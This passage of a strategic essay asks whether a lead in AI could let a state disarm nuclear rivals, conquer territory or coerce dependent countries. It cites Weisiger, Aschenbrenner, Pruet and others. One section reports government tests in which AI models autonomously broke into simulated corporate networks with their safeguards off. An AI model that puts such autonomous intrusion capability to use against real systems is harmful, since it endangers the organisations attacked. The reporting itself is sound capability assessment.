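Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* relies more on quantity. He imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, along with sensors that find the quietest submarines and swarms of tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces. If industry grew that fast, cost-exchange ratios would hardly matter. But his argument also assumes that factories would multiply quickly, which was already the least certain part of the growth models.

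Much also depends on whether the rival has time to adapt. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing improve ten times faster from 2030. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, sensing science would be fifty years ahead of the level planners had expected it to reach by that submarine's retirement. A navy cannot replace a fleet that quickly, though it can change how it uses one. Winter-Levy concedes that such gaps have occurred. From the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters, although it could never have destroyed them all.

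A window like that would be more dangerous if the rival did not know about it. Outsiders would easily notice millions of new sensors in the ocean, but they would not see a sudden improvement in how a government analysed the data it already had. Winter-Levy thinks political and institutional delays would outlast the technical ones even in a fast takeoff, because a president would need to trust an untested system before ordering an attack with hundreds of nuclear weapons.

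How much certainty a leading state would need before attacking is partly a political question. Most academic theorists hold that destroying 90 percent of a nuclear arsenal achieves nothing, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. American governments have long planned for damage limitation, because they consider losing two cities very different from losing twenty. A ruthless government might therefore attack, or threaten to, with an advantage that a cautious one would consider useless. Pimpale thinks more accurate weapons could also weaken moral restraint, because they would allow smaller warheads that cause far less fallout. He estimates that a strike might kill tens of thousands instead of millions. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that conventional weapons could threaten mobile nuclear forces without the attacker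 using nuclear weapons first.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument if AI improves gradually, because a rival needs only cheap countermeasures while an attacker must succeed almost perfectly. Their case is much less secure, as they accept, if AI produces decades of scientific progress in a few years. Horowitz notes that there is not yet any empirical evidence to settle the question.

Fear of a disarming strike could do harm long before any state could carry one out. Horowitz expects states that trust their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack to be careful about putting AI into nuclear systems, and states that doubt it to take more risks. A worried government might let algorithms judge whether an attack was coming, or let local commanders launch on their own authority. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav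 Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. A state trying to dominate could provoke its rivals into removing this kind of human judgment from their warning systems.

### What the hacking tests of 2026 measured

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, and AI's hacking skills have improved very quickly. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network. The model completed all 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts.

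By December the institute had built a harder network, called Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its designers had reviewed the network's security and had not deliberately built in a way to break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

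The test was a simulation, and its conditions favoured the model. The institute had switched off its safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. When the security company Irregular tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite".

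OpenAI labels a model "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

A nuclear command network is harder to attack than a company's. The American network includes more than 150 systems, and nuclear states use separate networks, different software and, in places, equipment with no digital parts. An intruder might have to stay inside for a long time, and being discovered could start a war. Even disabling the whole network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to pass on launch authority if its leaders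 were dead. The tests show that AI could do great damage to ordinary companies and government offices, but an attacker could more plausibly use it to delay a nuclear response than to prevent one.

### Why better planning and faster decisions might not win a war

Most countries have no nuclear weapons to protect them. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that a leader in AI could count on defeating such countries quickly. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the university's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) considers what AGI would add to an army by making better and faster decisions.

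Better decisions give only a limited advantage because a sensible enemy is unpredictable. Suppose a defender has enough troops to hold one of two mountain passes and picks one at random. Even the cleverest attacker, if it can send its army to only one pass, will meet the defenders half the time. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which succeeded, but the French and British could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might identify the best gamble but be unable to remove the risk. It might also have blind spots that an enemy could learn to exploit.

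Well-prepared defences also limit what planning can achieve. Dispersed, concealed troops with plenty of firepower can destroy any force that masses against them, so even the best route through would bring heavy losses. Hacking cannot reliably reach a computer that isn't connected to any network.

Faster drones and better surveillance would make an attacker stronger, but in Ukraine each side has answered the other's new weapons with jamming, netting and other countermeasures. Machines that give one side an advantage also become the enemy's main targets, so the attacker must keep replacing them and can fight only as fast as its factories allow. Weisiger adds that AI well short of AGI would give armies many of the benefits of speed, which makes being first to AGI less valuable.

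These arguments are strongest when the two sides have similar resources. An attacker with enough troops for both passes does not need to guess which one the defender has chosen. The need to replace lost machines restrains the leader much less if its factories can outproduce everyone else's. Countermeasures also take time, and Weisiger does not say what would happen if the leader's weapons changed faster than opponents could respond. He gives good reason to doubt that a lead in intelligence alone would be enough, but less reason to doubt that a lead in both intelligence and production would be.

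### Machines in place of soldiers, taxpayers and allies

Besides winning battles, Qin raised and fed its own armies and governed the land they took through its own officials. Cortés got his manpower from local allies, and Britain paid Indian soldiers out of Indian taxes. In each case the conqueror depended on large numbers of people, who could desert, rebel or demand something in return.

AI could make a state less dependent on human researchers, soldiers and police. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total mental work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Aschenbrenner thinks a dictator could have a robotic army and police that obeyed one person, with no risk of a coup or popular uprising.

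If he is right, Gilpin's argument about the costs of expansion would be much weaker. Suppose a conqueror collects 10 a year from a new province but spends 14 on the soldiers and officials who hold it. It loses 4 a year, and enough provinces like that would ruin it. If machines can do the same job for 5, the conqueror gains 5 a year, and conquest pays for itself as it did for Qin.

But if AI and robots produced most of a state's wealth at home, a conquered province's taxpayers and recruits would be worth little to it, so conquest would become less attractive even as it became easier. The motive would more likely be security, land or minerals. Conquered people would also lose a source of bargaining power. Qin gave its peasants land in return for military service, and a ruler who did not need conquered people's service would not have that reason to offer them anything.

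Officials may be easier to replace than soldiers. Much of Qin's advantage lay in registers, tax records and reports from the counties, and today's AI is far better at paperwork than at patrolling a street. Robots are improving quickly, but the evidence comes from simple settings. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that, in its own proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. At that rate, a robot would complete 20 tasks in a row only 44 percent of the time. The same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid, and the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Nobody was trying to stop the robot in either test, whereas a robotic garrison would face resistance.

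Weisiger also objects that conquerors often fail for reasons other than a lack of troops, as the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq showed. He doubts that AI could write propaganda persuasive enough to turn people against their own vital interests, and thinks that people who suspected a foreign AI of manipulating them would resist more stubbornly. His argument is convincing for a conqueror that wants a cooperative population, but it applies less to one that would settle for obedience and has machines watching everybody, which is the case Aschenbrenner fears.

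Machines would also help defenders. Weisiger expects well-supplied positions with advanced AI to become even harder to attack, and a small country with few soldiers could gain a lot from robots guarding its borders. The balance would then depend on how many machines each side could build and control. Pimpale's forecast does not depend on progress in robotics, so a leader might become able to disarm a rival years before it could occupy one.

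### Governments that depend on AI companies

Hui argues that Qin succeeded because its government raised soldiers and revenue itself, whereas European kings weakened themselves by relying on middlemen such as mercenary captains, lenders and buyers of offices. The American government buys access to the most advanced AI from the companies that make it, much as those kings hired regiments from mercenary captains. Hui did not write about technology companies, so this comparison is an inference.

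The similarity is closest in money and control. Pruet and colleagues put the Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing at about $140 billion in 2025, and think private spending on advanced AI may exceed the military research budget of almost every country. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined total of as much as $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune reported that October, though not all of it is for AI. By contrast, the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had a ceiling of $200 million, according to Patell and Guest. A customer that small has limited influence over its suppliers, and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic suggested that a company may refuse some kinds of work.

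A country's lead is also less useful in a crisis if its government cannot direct the country's computers. Suppose the leader has 75 units of computing power and can turn 10 percent of it to military use within a month, while its rival has 15 units and can turn 60 percent. The leader then has 7.5 units for military use and the rival has 9. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a country takes to make this switch, which they call compute mobilisation latency, because computers scattered among private firms might be of little use against a rival that had already integrated its own with its army. Hui's idea of mobilisation capacity applies here to chips instead of peasants.

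The comparison with European kings fails in several ways, however. The kings weakened themselves mainly by giving away future income, but a government that rents AI with this year's taxes keeps its future income and can tax the companies if they prosper. Mercenaries deserted when the money ran out, whereas AI companies have far more money than the government pays them. Patell and Guest point out that defence contractors already make many American military systems. The coalition that defeated Iraq in 1991 fought largely with weapons bought from private firms, and this did not weaken its armies.

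The American government also has powers over companies that a bankrupt king did not have over his lenders. By December 2026, according to the publication Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while a draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three had become law, and they would mostly give the government power to stop a company, not to direct its work.

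On balance, the United States still looks more like Britain in 1800, which used private wealth without losing control of its navy, than like Habsburg Spain. The comparison with middlemen would be stronger if the government could no longer judge what it was buying, or if only the companies had staff who could run the systems its armed forces relied on. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends less on the technology than on how well institutions absorb it. China's tighter control might help its institutions do that, but only if its officials make good decisions about what to build.

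### Dominance without conquest

If other countries came to depend on one country's AI for their factories, hospitals and armies, the leader could get its way by threatening to withdraw the service, and might not need to invade or disarm anybody.

Winter-Levy doubts that a lead in AI could be turned into control over a nuclear power. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but have had very limited success in making it do anything it strongly opposes. Sanctions, hacking and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states generally have a poor record. North Korea's independence has left it poor, though, and it has been able to trade with China throughout. If one country or bloc had outgrown all the others, a government that refused its terms might have no such trading partner.

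Countries without nuclear weapons would find it harder to refuse. Pruet and colleagues warn that if advanced AI requires resources only the United States and perhaps China can afford, other countries risk becoming militarily irrelevant unless they reach international agreements. Their dependence would also grow with use. Suppose a country rents AI that raises its output from 100 to 150. If the leader cut it off after a year, output would fall back to about 100. After ten years, when the people who used to do the work had retired and firms had reorganised around the machines, it might fall to 70. The leader could then threaten the country with the loss of more than half its output, rather than a third.

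Customers therefore lose least by refusing the service early, though that is when the danger seems remote and the service is most attractive. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain among democratic countries now, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and across countries. A customer with several suppliers is much harder to threaten. Preparing early would also suit the approach of Frelinger and Mueller, who think it is dangerous for states to believe that whoever builds AGI first will keep an overwhelming advantage, because that belief drives them to race.

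A nuclear-armed rival could probably keep its territory and its government under such an order. But it might lose its foreign markets and its say in how the world regulates AI, and the leader might win over its allies with better offers. Weisiger notes that great powers care about many issues beyond their core interests, and threats of nuclear war over those issues are hard to believe. The leader would be the hegemon in a unipolar world, dominant almost everywhere except inside the borders of the few states that could still destroy its cities.
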